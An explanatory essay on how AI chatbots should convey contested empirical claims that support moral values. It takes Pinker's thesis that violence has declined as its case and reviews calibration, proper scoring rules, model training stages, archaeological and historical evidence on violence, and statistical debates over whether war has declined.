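# How AI systems should represent disputed facts that support moral values

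## When a value rests on a disputed fact

People often defend a moral view with a factual claim, and sometimes researchers disagree about that claim. Suppose a user asks an AI chatbot whether humanity has become less violent. The chatbot might reply that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen over the centuries, and that states, courts, trade and democracy brought it down. The first claim is statistical and compares the number of violent deaths with the number of people. The second credits modern institutions with the decline. The user did not ask about institutions, but will probably come away thinking somewhat better of them.

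The psychologist Steven Pinker is a well-known source of this pairing. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a companion page to his 2011 book on the long decline of violence, he writes that so far as ideas drove the decline, they were the ideas of "Enlightenment humanism", a secular morality that grew out of the Age of Reason. He thinks this morality is the closest thing to a unified theory of the decline. He also contrasts liberal democracies, founded on human rights, with regimes founded on utopian ideologies, and cites data in which democracies have been far less murderous. Pinker openly holds the morality as well as the theory. This doesn't count against his numbers, since a writer can admire an institution and also be right about what it did. But his readers get the statistic and the admiration together, and so does anyone who gets a summary of the book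 from a chatbot.

### Facts, values and the premise between them

A moral argument that rests on a disputed fact has three parts. A *contested empirical claim* is a statement about how the world is on which informed researchers still disagree. A *normative conclusion* is a statement about what is good or right, or what people ought to do. A *bridging premise* is the moral premise that links the empirical claim to the conclusion.

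The demand for a bridge between facts and values goes back to David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that Hume meant no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. On one milder reading, a person who already has moral concepts, acquired through feelings of approval and disapproval, can draw particular moral conclusions from facts about causes and effects. On both readings, something evaluative has to come from somewhere other than the statistics.

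Written out in full, the argument behind the chatbot's reply looks like this:

1. Violence has fallen over the long run. (Factual, and contested.)
2. Certain institutions, such as courts and liberal democracy, caused the fall. (Factual, and contested.)
3. Less violence is better than more. (Moral: the bridging premise.)
4. So people should preserve those institutions. (Moral: the normative conclusion.)

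Almost everyone accepts that less violence is better. Nearly all the expert disagreement is about whether violence fell and why. People can mistakenly extend their justified certainty about the moral premise to these factual claims, so that a historian who questions medieval homicide figures sounds unsure whether murder is bad.

The list also omits two premises. The evidence is about past violence, while the decision to preserve an institution depends on its future effects. Pinker argues that violence has declined and treats whether it might rise again as a separate question. The conclusion therefore also requires the factual premise that the institutions will keep holding violence down, and the moral premise that this benefit justifies whatever else they do. Even the claim that violence fell involves some moral judgement, because someone has to choose between counting deaths and counting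 deaths per head, and Pinker gives partly moral reasons for counting per head.

A value can survive the discovery that a factual premise supporting it is false. Courts may be worth preserving because they are fair, whatever their effect on the homicide rate, so a person who learned that violence had not fallen would lose one reason for preserving them but could keep the others. Similarly, a developer can want an AI model to value the rule of law without needing the model to treat the decline of violence as settled.

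People's values can also influence which facts they believe. Basl and Coons, in *Ought to Is*, point to the strong correlations between political ideology and beliefs about climate change or the effects of gun control, and presume that people partly see the world in ways that suit their moral outlook. They call this a poor way to form beliefs, and add that it threatens the common ground on which people with different moral outlooks can talk. Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, accuses some of his critics of this. He says they reason that if tribal peoples are violent then war is inevitable, that war can't be inevitable, and therefore that tribal peoples aren't violent. Whether or not that is fair to the critics, an admirer of modern institutions could make the same kind of mistake by reasoning that these institutions must have reduced violence because they are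 good.

### Degrees of belief and how to score them

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. When an argument depends on several contested claims, the credence that all of them are true falls quickly. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.8 that violence has fallen and 0.6 that, if it has, the named institutions caused the fall. Their credence that both claims are true should then be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, slightly below one half, even though each claim seemed more likely than not.

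A language model's credence is harder to determine. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to estimate it: ask the model for a probability, train a separate estimator, or sample many answers and count how often each one appears. These methods can give different results. For example, a model that has just read that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time will repeat that figure correctly if asked, but it will use different probabilities when it generates simulated tosses.

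*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims held with that confidence are true. Take ten claims, eight of them true, and three people who each attach a single credence to all ten:

| Credence in each of the ten claims | Claims that are true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | Calibrated |
| 0.95 | 8 | Overconfident |
| 0.6 | 8 | Underconfident |

Calibration can only be judged across a set of claims, so nobody can tell from the violence question alone whether a person who gave it 0.8 is calibrated. It is also a fairly limited virtue, since the person in the top row can be calibrated without knowing which two of the ten claims are false.

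To reward both calibration and knowledge, statisticians use *scoring rules*, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. If her credence is 0.8 and she says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain, it rises to 0.8. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) works through a similar case, in which a forecaster who is 70 percent sure of one outcome raises her expected score from 0.54 to 0.7 by claiming certainty.

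According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Write p for the stated probability that a claim is true, and let y be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The two standard rules are penalties, so lower is better:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −log p if the claim is true, and −log(1 − p) if it is false

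To see why the Brier score rewards honesty, take a forecaster whose real credence is q but who is free to state any p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the last term, only (p − q)², which is smallest, at zero, when she states exactly what she believes. With the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and again the only solution is p = q. Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* when reporting your true belief is the only way to get the best expected score, and both of these rules are strictly proper. Right-or-wrong marking is not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it depends only on which side of one half a probability falls, so 0.51 and 0.99 get the same mark.

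For the people in the table, the average Brier penalty is 0.16 for the one who said 0.8, 0.18 for the one who said 0.95 and 0.20 for the one who said 0.6. The logarithmic penalties (using natural logarithms) are 0.50, 0.64 and 0.59, in the same order. The calibrated person does best under both scores, but the person who said 0.6 does worst under the Brier score and the person who said 0.95 does worst under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. A credence of 0.99 in a false claim gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

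Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Some newer training methods try to fix this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to report their confidence under proper scoring rules, and *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the Brier score with the usual reward for correct answers, so that a model gets the highest total only by being both accurate and suitably confident. However, these methods need an answer key, and nobody has one for whether violence has declined over the long run.

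### From text to assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text across a huge and varied collection of documents. *Midtraining* is a late stage of pretraining in which developers add selected documents. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. The data are usually more specialised than in the main run, and the stage is shorter than that run but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is unusually open about the proportions for one family of models, reporting up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis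 via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the same family at 45 billion.

Pretraining normally applies the logarithmic score to a model's predictions of words. A model therefore does well by matching how often people write something, and they may write it more often, or more confidently, than the evidence warrants. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model at this stage learns the distribution of language in its training text, and that real training text contains errors and half-truths. The people who choose the documents therefore have some influence over what the model will treat as likely.

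Developers choose training documents with values in mind as well as skills. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage of training on machine-written documents about how a model should behave. They found that two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values depending on which documents they had trained on. Values also guide post-training. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that this stage aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of what its models should be like.

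All this raises two questions about values that lean on contested facts.

Teaching a model a value through selected evidence may damage its calibration. A developer who wants a model to care about liberal institutions might generate thousands of documents explaining why they matter, many of which cite the decline of violence. Even if every citation were accurate, the model would have trained on the supporting evidence far more often than on the objections, and it might end up assigning a probability of 0.97 to a claim that deserves 0.7. Checking that the model had taken up the value would not reveal the error. Hu and colleagues treat alignment (whether a model's behaviour follows human goals) and calibration as separate properties, and warn that improving one need not improve the other.

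A chatbot that states the decline as settled fact may overstate the evidence, but one that hedges its whole reply treats the wrongness of killing as an open question too. Models also tend to understate disagreement. Hu and colleagues describe survey experiments in which models answered nuanced questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, as though people agreed. A good reply should express doubt about the statistics and the causes but not about the moral premise, in the few sentences that someone with a casual question will read.

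## The claim that violence has declined, and its data

"Violence has declined" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others. Pinker (2011), in *A History of Violence*, a lecture that came out just before *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, describes six separate declines:

1. *The pacification process.* From about 5,000 years ago, states suppressed the raiding and feuding of people who had lived without governments.
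2. *The civilizing process.* Homicide rates in Europe fell between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century.
3. *The humanitarian revolution.* Mostly from the eighteenth century, states gave up judicial torture, slavery and execution for minor crimes.
4. *The long peace.* The great powers have fought no direct war with each other since 1945, or since 1953 if the Korean War counts.
5. *The new peace.* Armed conflicts of other kinds, mainly civil wars, became rarer and less deadly after the Cold War.
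6. *The rights revolutions.* In recent decades, violence against racial minorities, women, children, gay people and animals has fallen.

Pinker sees four general forces behind these declines. The first is the state, which he calls Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes. By punishing attackers, it removes both the incentive to attack and the need for revenge. The second is trade, which makes other people more valuable alive than dead. Third, reading, journalism and travel help people sympathise with a wider range of others. Fourth, education pushes people to think more abstractly, which makes it harder to justify putting their own group first. The book adds a fifth force, growing respect for the interests and values of women.

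The evidence for these causes is thinner than the evidence for the declines, and much of it is about timing. Pinker argues that wealth can't explain the reforms of the eighteenth century, because English incomes hardly grew until the nineteenth, whereas book production had become 25 times more efficient by 1700. This is a decent argument against wealth but a weaker one for books, since many other things also changed in Europe over those years. For the postwar period, he can cite regression analyses by the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal, in which democracy, trade and membership of international organisations each predicted peace.

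Pinker says the decline is "not guaranteed to continue" and that a new fanatical ideology or a stolen nuclear weapon could reverse it. In his answers to readers, he also lists earlier reversals, including the crime wave of the 1960s and the civil wars that followed decolonisation. He thinks civil wars, terrorism and wars involving non-democracies depend too much on individuals to predict, but he expects slavery and wars between developed states not to return for some time.

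### Death rates before states

Pinker compared violent deaths in societies with and without states. In 20 collections of prehistoric skeletons, violence accounted for about 15 percent of deaths on average and for as many as 60 percent. In 27 recent societies outside state control, war killed an average of 524 per 100,000 people a year. For the whole world in the twentieth century, including its genocides and man-made famines, the figures were about 3 percent of deaths and 60 per 100,000 people a year.

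The percentage of deaths that are violent is easy to confuse with the yearly rate of violent deaths. Thomson and Halstead (2023), in *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, point out that the same percentage means a higher yearly risk where people die young. *The prehistoric psychopath*, their later article in Works in Progress on the same research, converts 14 percent of hunter-gatherer deaths into 420 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, which implies about 3,000 deaths from all causes. In a population with 800 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly the world's rate today, 14 percent would be only 112. Comparing percentages therefore understates how dangerous societies were where people died young, and yearly rates are the better measure.

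Critics have mostly attacked the samples. Mogensen (2021), in *Is War Declining?*, reviews the objections to the work of the economist Samuel Bowles, one of Pinker's main sources on hunter-gatherers. Bowles looked for every study that reported relevant deaths, and found that warfare caused 14 percent of deaths on average. Such a search tends to miss societies that had no fighting to report. Bowles also counted killings by outsiders. Paraguayans shot all 46 of the Ache of Paraguay whom he counted as war deaths, and Venezuelans committed the killings he counted for the Hiwi. When the anthropologist Douglas Fry removed these two groups and two others that he thought unrepresentative, the average fell to 7 percent.

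Fry and Söderberg also drew a random sample of mobile foraging societies from a standard anthropological list. They found no killings by more than one attacker in about half of these societies, which makes constant warfare look unlikely. According to Mogensen, Bowles replied that all these societies were already living under at least the formal authority of a state, and that the Inupiaq of Alaska had fought a great deal before the state arrived. If he is right, Fry's peaceful foragers may be evidence for Pinker's theory that states reduce violence. More studies of living foragers seem unlikely to settle this, because a society that an ethnographer can observe has usually had some contact with a state.

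Thomson and Halstead assembled a much larger set of evidence: 13,732 skeletons from before farming, and eight recent hunter-gatherer societies chosen for their likely resemblance to prehistoric ones. Pinker calls their analysis the most sophisticated to date and reproduces its rates:

| Population | Evidence | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers, recent | Ethnography | 124 |
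| Hunter-gatherers, before farming | Skeletons | 103 |
| Small-scale farmers, recent | Ethnography | 595 |
| Early farmers | Skeletons | 277 |
| World, twentieth century | Modern records | 75 |
| World, early twenty-first century | Modern records | 8 |

By these figures, hunter-gatherers were about a quarter as violent as Pinker's data implied, and Thomson and Halstead call his 15 percent "much too high" for people who lived before farming. Pinker accepts that his early data were limited and noisy. He also notes that all four of the ancient and small-scale rates are still higher than the twentieth century's, and that he meant to compare people with and without states, not hunter-gatherers with everyone else. The high rates among stateless farmers support that comparison. They are weaker evidence about the first states, because the states in his lecture's comparison are all from the twentieth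 century or later.

Newer evidence also suggests that violence rose before it fell. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) compiles data on 2,363 people from the Neolithic, when farming spread through Europe. About 11 percent had skull injuries, and about 3 percent had injuries that were fatal or at least had not healed. For earlier European hunter-gatherers, the best available figure is 46 skull injuries among roughly 2,000 burials, or 2.3 percent. Many of those burials had no surviving skull, so the true gap is probably smaller, but Fibiger and colleagues still conclude that violence increased after people took up farming. The essay *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* describes the whole history as an upside-down U, with moderate violence among nomadic foragers, a steep rise as societies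 settled and grew more complex, and a fall once states consolidated.

Farming can't be the whole explanation, however. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* covers 10,000 years in northern Chile, during which people lived in small groups without strong central authority. Violence was endemic throughout, and lethal violence increased sharply in the later periods. This fits Pinker's view of statelessness fairly well. But *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* links peace to two factors other than government, a stable climate and low population pressure. It uses skull and face injuries among 7,983 adults from the Central Andes.

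The skeletal evidence that hunter-gatherers were more violent than people in the twentieth century isn't firm, because the comparison can change direction with one assumption. Marks of lethal violence appear on about 1.7 percent of the skeletons. Thomson and Halstead doubled this to 3.4 percent to allow for killings that left no trace, a step they describe as involving "a good deal of guesswork". This correction produces the rate of 103 per 100,000. Without it the rate would be about 51, below the twentieth century's 75. Some correction is certainly right, since only 68 percent of victims in modern fatal assaults have any injury to the skeleton, according to *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*. Dividing 51 by 0.68 gives 75, the same as the twentieth-century rate. Old bones are also incomplete, which argues for a larger correction.

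The ethnographic figure avoids this problem but rests on eight societies, three of them from northern Australia. Rates vary widely between foraging societies. Works in Progress gives 6.6 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year for the Hadza of Tanzania and 330 for the Murngin of Australia. The skeletons are poorly spread over time and place. Thomson and Halstead report that 52 percent come from California and only 154 are more than 14,000 years old. A single cemetery, Jebel Sahaba in the Nile Valley, accounts for almost all of the high rate in the oldest period. In *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (2021), Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues re-examined the 61 people buried there and found over 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed, so old excavations can undercount violence too. Thomson and Halstead also think that better medical care may explain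 the twentieth century's lower rate of violent death, in which case hunter-gatherers may have attacked each other no more often than modern people did.

None of this is evidence that prehistory was peaceful. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* summarizes the surveys as showing that mobile foragers do wage war, though its scale, frequency and severity vary widely. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* notes that injury data don't distinguish fights within a group from attacks by another group, so injury counts can't easily measure how much war there was. In *War Before History*, Ferguson (2008) argues that war emerged from a warless background, but he says most archaeologists take a middle position, seeing no evidence of war among many early peoples but not concluding that there was a time before war.

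### Homicide, punishment and everyday violence

The evidence is much better for periods with written records. The historical criminologist Manuel Eisner collected every estimate he could find of English homicide rates back to about 1200. In Pinker's plot of these estimates, the rate falls from a high of about 100 per 100,000 people a year, in medieval Oxford, to around one today. Pinker estimates that a modern English person is about 50 times less likely to be murdered than a medieval one, and he finds the same pattern in every European country with statistics.

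These figures come from coroners' and town records. Homicide is the best crime to follow over centuries because, in Pinker's words, "a dead body is hard to explain away". The rates also depend on population estimates, which he concedes are shaky for small places in the distant past. Medicine could also exaggerate the fall, since surgeons now save people who would once have died of their wounds. Pinker answers that doctors saved few lives before the late nineteenth century, by which time many of the declines he describes had already happened, and that rape and robbery have since risen and fallen along with homicide.

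Even if the medieval estimates are twice the true rates and modern medicine prevents half of the deaths that would otherwise occur, a fiftyfold fall in homicide shrinks to about twelvefold, which is still enormous. The claim that homicide declined is therefore much more secure than any claim about prehistory. Even people who dispute Pinker's prehistoric numbers accept it. Works in Progress, for example, credits capable states with helping to drive down European homicide after the Middle Ages. The main limit is that this long series covers only Europe.

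The evidence that judicial cruelty has declined consists mostly of changes in the law. Pinker counts 222 capital offences in eighteenth-century England, including poaching and robbing a rabbit warren, and four by 1861. In seventeenth-century America, most executions were for crimes other than homicide. Slavery was once legal in much of the world, and Mauritania became the last country to abolish it, in 1980. Nobody seriously disputes these dates, but a graph of abolitions counts laws rather than victims. Some governments still torture people in secret, and human traffickers still operate. Pinker replies that a hidden and illegal practice is very different from one that a state carries out openly and with public approval. He is surely right, but his reply doesn't establish how many people still suffer.

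The figures on everyday violence are more recent and mostly American. Pinker reports that lynchings fell from about 150 a year to none, that rape has fallen by 80 percent since the early 1970s, and that wife-beating has fallen by two-thirds. Police figures for such crimes depend on victims coming forward, so Pinker prefers surveys that ask people what has happened to them. Victims can conceal things in surveys too, but people have probably become more willing to talk about rape and domestic violence since the 1970s, which would make the measured fall too small. A bigger weakness is that he mixes these crimes with attitudes to homosexuality, the number of vegetarians and laws against spanking. These may well reflect the same moral change, but they aren't counts of violent acts. The crime figures also don't show whether violence fell in countries without similar surveys.

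### War before and after 1945

For larger wars, Pinker relies on the Correlates of War project, whose data begin in 1816. For earlier centuries, he uses work by individual scholars, including the political scientist Jack Levy's list of great-power wars over 500 years. As Pinker presents Levy's data, the great powers were almost always fighting each other five centuries ago and did so less and less often afterwards. Their wars became deadlier until about 1950, but after that they became less deadly as well as rarer and shorter.

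Estimates of death tolls from before the nineteenth century can be very unreliable. Pinker's estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 36 million, which would make it one of the worst events in history relative to world population. Mogensen calls the number implausible because it comes from comparing censuses taken before and after the rebellion, which had damaged the administration that conducted them. Pinker himself warns of "historical myopia", since small atrocities of the distant past have mostly vanished from the record.

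The evidence for the long peace doesn't depend on such estimates, since there have been no great-power wars after Korea. People can argue about which countries are great powers, and Mogensen mentions that China's status affects whether the Korean War counts as a great-power war. Still, the absence of such wars since then is about as well established as a historical fact can be. Whether it reflects a lasting change or luck is a separate, statistical question.

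The standard source for smaller conflicts is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which works with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) on a series that starts in 1946. The series includes any conflict that involves a government and causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Pinker used it to show that civil wars multiplied until about 1990 and then declined somewhat. He also used it to show that deaths had dropped because wars between states, which used to kill far more people, had become rare. He added that one could almost say "the world is putting an end to war."

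Battle deaths are an incomplete measure of war. Mogensen notes that they generally exclude civilians who die because of the fighting, whose numbers are extremely hard to establish. They also exclude the wounded. In 1750 armies had fewer than two wounded soldiers for every one killed, and today they have more than six. If the ratios were exactly two and six, deaths could fall by more than half while the total number of soldiers killed or wounded stayed the same. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who studied these ratios, still found that casualties had fallen when she included the wounded.

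### The newest figures

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most in any year since 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen reached 1,000 battle deaths, the threshold for a war, which was the most since 1992. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, at least 94,700 of them in Russia's war against Ukraine.

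*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) divides PRIO's rounded total of 245,000 deaths in 2025 into about 153,000 in conflicts involving states, 14,500 in conflicts between other groups such as drug cartels, and 76,500 in one-sided attacks on civilians. (The abstract gives "more than 255,000", but the parts add up to 244,000.) PRIO puts the 2024 total at 188,000, so deaths rose by about 57,000 in a year. Deaths in one-sided attacks rose by even more, from 14,200 to 76,500. Most of the 2025 victims of these attacks died in Sudan, many of them in the massacre at El Fasher. That massacre therefore explains much of the increase from 2024 to 2025, though the wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the high total in both years.

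Death totals vary widely from year to year. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) reports a drop from 310,000 deaths in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023. Totals also change as new information comes in. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first counted almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, but PRIO now gives 188,000. The number of conflicts can also mislead, because a country with five small insurgencies counts five times. The 65 conflicts of 2025 took place in 35 countries.

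Even after allowing for all this, recent data weaken the case for the new peace. In 2015, Pinker said that the decline of violence had reversed in only one area, civil wars (Harvard Gazette, 2015). Conflicts between states have now increased too, and according to PRIO, every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year after the Cold War. That is 13 of the 37 years since 1989, too many to treat as a brief fluctuation. *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* places the recent increases below late Cold War levels, so one could still argue that war kills fewer people than it did during the Cold War. But it is no longer true that armed conflict has been declining ever since the Cold War ended.

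The new conflicts hardly change the older comparisons. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths is 3 per 100,000. To match the twentieth century's average rate of 75, about six million people would have to die violently every year. The wars in Ukraine and Sudan also have no bearing on whether English towns were more dangerous in 1300 than they are now. The long peace, in the strict sense, has held too, since no two great powers have fought each other directly in any of the new conflicts.

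The low rate of 8 per 100,000 should be treated with the same caution because it comes from only two decades. A war that killed 5 percent of humanity would by itself add 50 per 100,000 to the average yearly rate for the century. Thomson and Halstead cite estimates that the chance of a great-power war in the next 30 years is around one in ten, so they decline to say whether the twenty-first century will turn out less violent than the hunter-gatherer past.

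The table ranks the claims from best to worst supported. It splits the claim about life before states in two, because the evidence is stronger for farmers than for hunter-gatherers.

| Claim | Main data | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| States abolished judicial torture, slavery and most capital offences | Dates of laws; execution records | Counts laws better than victims | Very strong |
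| European homicide fell greatly after the Middle Ages | Eisner's series from coroners' and town records | Uncertain medieval populations; covers Europe | Strong |
| Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War | Levy's list; Correlates of War | May be luck, not a lasting change | Strong as a record, disputed as a trend |
| Everyday violence against women and minorities has fallen in recent decades | Crime surveys and records, mostly American | Short series from few countries | Moderate to strong |
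| Stateless farmers suffered more violence than people in modern states | Ethnography; Neolithic skeletons | Patchy samples; little on the first states | Moderate |
| Hunter-gatherers suffered more violence than people in the twentieth century | Eight societies; 13,732 skeletons | Depends on a guessed correction and on medical care | Weak to moderate |
| Armed conflict has kept declining since the Cold War | Uppsala and PRIO counts | High death tolls since 2013; record number of conflicts in 2025 | Weak: true at first, then reversed |

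## Testing statistically whether war has declined

The great powers have not fought each other since the Korean War, but that could be luck. If such wars broke out once a century on average, there would still be about a 50% chance of going seventy years without one. In *Pinker versus Taleb*, the economist Michael Spagat (2017) therefore distinguishes a decline in actual violence from a decline in the risk of violence, which concerns what might easily have happened. The decline in actual violence needs no statistical test, since the two world wars killed far more people than any war since, so the dispute is about whether the risk has declined.

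Most of the studies start from the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker and meteorologist who analysed the wars of 1820 to 1945. He found that wars began at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and that their sizes followed a distribution in which huge wars are rare but far from impossible. Together these make a *stationary* model, in which the rules that generate wars never change. If the wars since 1945 fit the model, the apparent decline may be due to chance.

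### Why a trend is hard to see

In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, rare, very large events account for much of the total, so the average stabilizes only after many events. War deaths are an extreme case. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

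The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using the Correlates of War data. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found that sizes fit a *power law*, in which frequency is proportional to size raised to a negative power:

frequency of wars that kill about x soldiers ∝ x^(−1.53)

chance that a war kills more than x soldiers ∝ x^(−0.53)

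The second line comes from adding up the first over all sizes above x. If x grows tenfold, the chance of a war larger than x falls only by a factor of 10^0.53, or about 3.4, so each tenfold step up in size accounts for about three times as many deaths as the step below it. The average for any few decades therefore depends mostly on whether they include one of the largest wars. When the exponent in the first line is between 1 and 2, as it is here, a power law has no finite mean, and the average never settles however much data anyone collects.

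Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If American heights followed a power law with today's average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people before reaching an enormous one, and during those runs might well conclude that Americans were shrinking.

Clauset and Walter's team offer a reason why wars behave like this. They followed battle deaths from year to year in the conflicts of 1946 to 2008 and wrote the change as

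deaths next year = λ × deaths this year,

where λ is above 1 if the war escalates. In civil wars, λ was exactly 1 in 44 percent of cases, though this is partly because record-keepers had spread a total evenly over several years. In the rest, big increases were about as common as equally big decreases, and some wars became ten or even a hundred times deadlier within a year. A few such multiplications can turn a minor war into a vast one. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states kept the risk of escalating further. Whether a war stays small thus seems to depend a good deal on what happens after it starts, so decades in which no war ran away are fairly weak evidence that none could have.

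### Two thousand years of conflicts

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, made the best-known attack on the claim that war has declined. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts since Boudica's revolt against the Romans in AD 60, nearly all with more than 3,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb split long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years, because treating more than a century of Mongol invasions as one event makes the Middle Ages look worse. They analyzed both the raw deaths and deaths rescaled to today's world population.

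Their case against a trend is based mainly on the gaps between conflicts. In the raw data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and individual gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty years without such a conflict is therefore not unusual. At a constant rate of one every 93 years, a given 60-year period would have a 52 percent chance of having none.

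Cirillo and Taleb also estimated how many people large conflicts kill on average. Their fitted curve has an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. They transformed the data to respect that limit and calculated the mean of the corrected curve, which they call the shadow mean. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, rescaled to today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, while the mean of the recorded conflicts is 17.7 million. The ratio of the shadow mean to the recorded mean falls from 2.9 to 1.85 as the minimum size rises from 50,000 deaths to a million. The recorded mean is too low because a limited sample usually misses the worst events.

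This result estimates the level of risk but gives little evidence of whether that risk has risen or fallen, because the same correction would apply before and after 1945. It also relies on extending the curve far beyond anything that has happened. In their fit to the raw data, one conflict in a thousand kills about 800 million people, roughly eleven times the 73 million they attribute to the Second World War. Their estimates hardly changed when they removed or resampled conflicts. This suggests that mistakes in the historical record don't affect the estimates much, but it can't establish that the curve continues that far.

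*The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a version of Cirillo and Taleb's analysis for historians and political scientists, draws two different conclusions. One passage says that the data are neither for nor against a structural change: "we cannot say." A few pages later, the paper says that "humanity seems to be as belligerent as always." Taleb repeats the second, much stronger claim in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he writes that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing". *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of forecasting methods, likewise reports that the data show no decline in human belligerence. The long gaps between huge wars support "we cannot say" but not "has not been decreasing", which would need evidence that the risk had stayed the same.

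Spagat illustrates this objection with a coin. Suppose a fair coin gives 250 heads in 500 tosses, then somebody bends it and the next 50 tosses give 35 heads. A test of all 550 tosses doesn't reject fairness, because 285 heads is only ten more than expected. A test of the last 50 does, because a fair coin gives a result that lopsided less than 1 percent of the time. He argues that Cirillo and Taleb fitted a model without a trend to two thousand years of conflict, failed to reject it, and concluded that there was no trend. They also tested the years since 1945 separately and found that the slope of deaths was only 0.37 standard deviations from no trend. But a test for a slope within that period could miss a sudden drop to a lower, steady level.

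Spagat also objects to the model's strong assumption that one process has generated wars from Boudica's revolt to the present. He further complains that Cirillo and Taleb were refusing to share their data when he gave his talk, so nobody else could check it.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier article by Taleb, Pinker says that his book never claimed that the mean of the distribution of war deaths had changed, and notes that power laws of the kind fitted to wars have no calculable mean. He describes his graphs as summaries of the past and points out that most of the declines in the book have nothing to do with war between states. His point about the mean is a fair defence, since much of the later analysis by Cirillo and Taleb is about that mean. But he also argues that the long peace is probably not a lucky streak. That is a claim about risk, and Cirillo and Taleb's work on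 the gaps between wars bears on it.

### Counting large wars since 1823

Clauset's study is easier to assess because it uses public data and compares the postwar period with earlier ones. He counts a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter by size. States began 19 such wars between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

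Clauset simulated many histories to find out whether luck could explain the difference. Each kept the real starting dates and gave every war a size picked at random from the 95 real sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Only 11 percent contained anything like the years 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. Under his model, the era of the world wars was more unusual than the peace that followed.

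Clauset also ran the simulations forward. If large wars keep starting at the post-1940 rate, the long peace will take about another hundred years to become statistically significant. If no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner. He concludes that any change in the causes of war can't have been dramatic, but he doesn't claim to have ruled one out.

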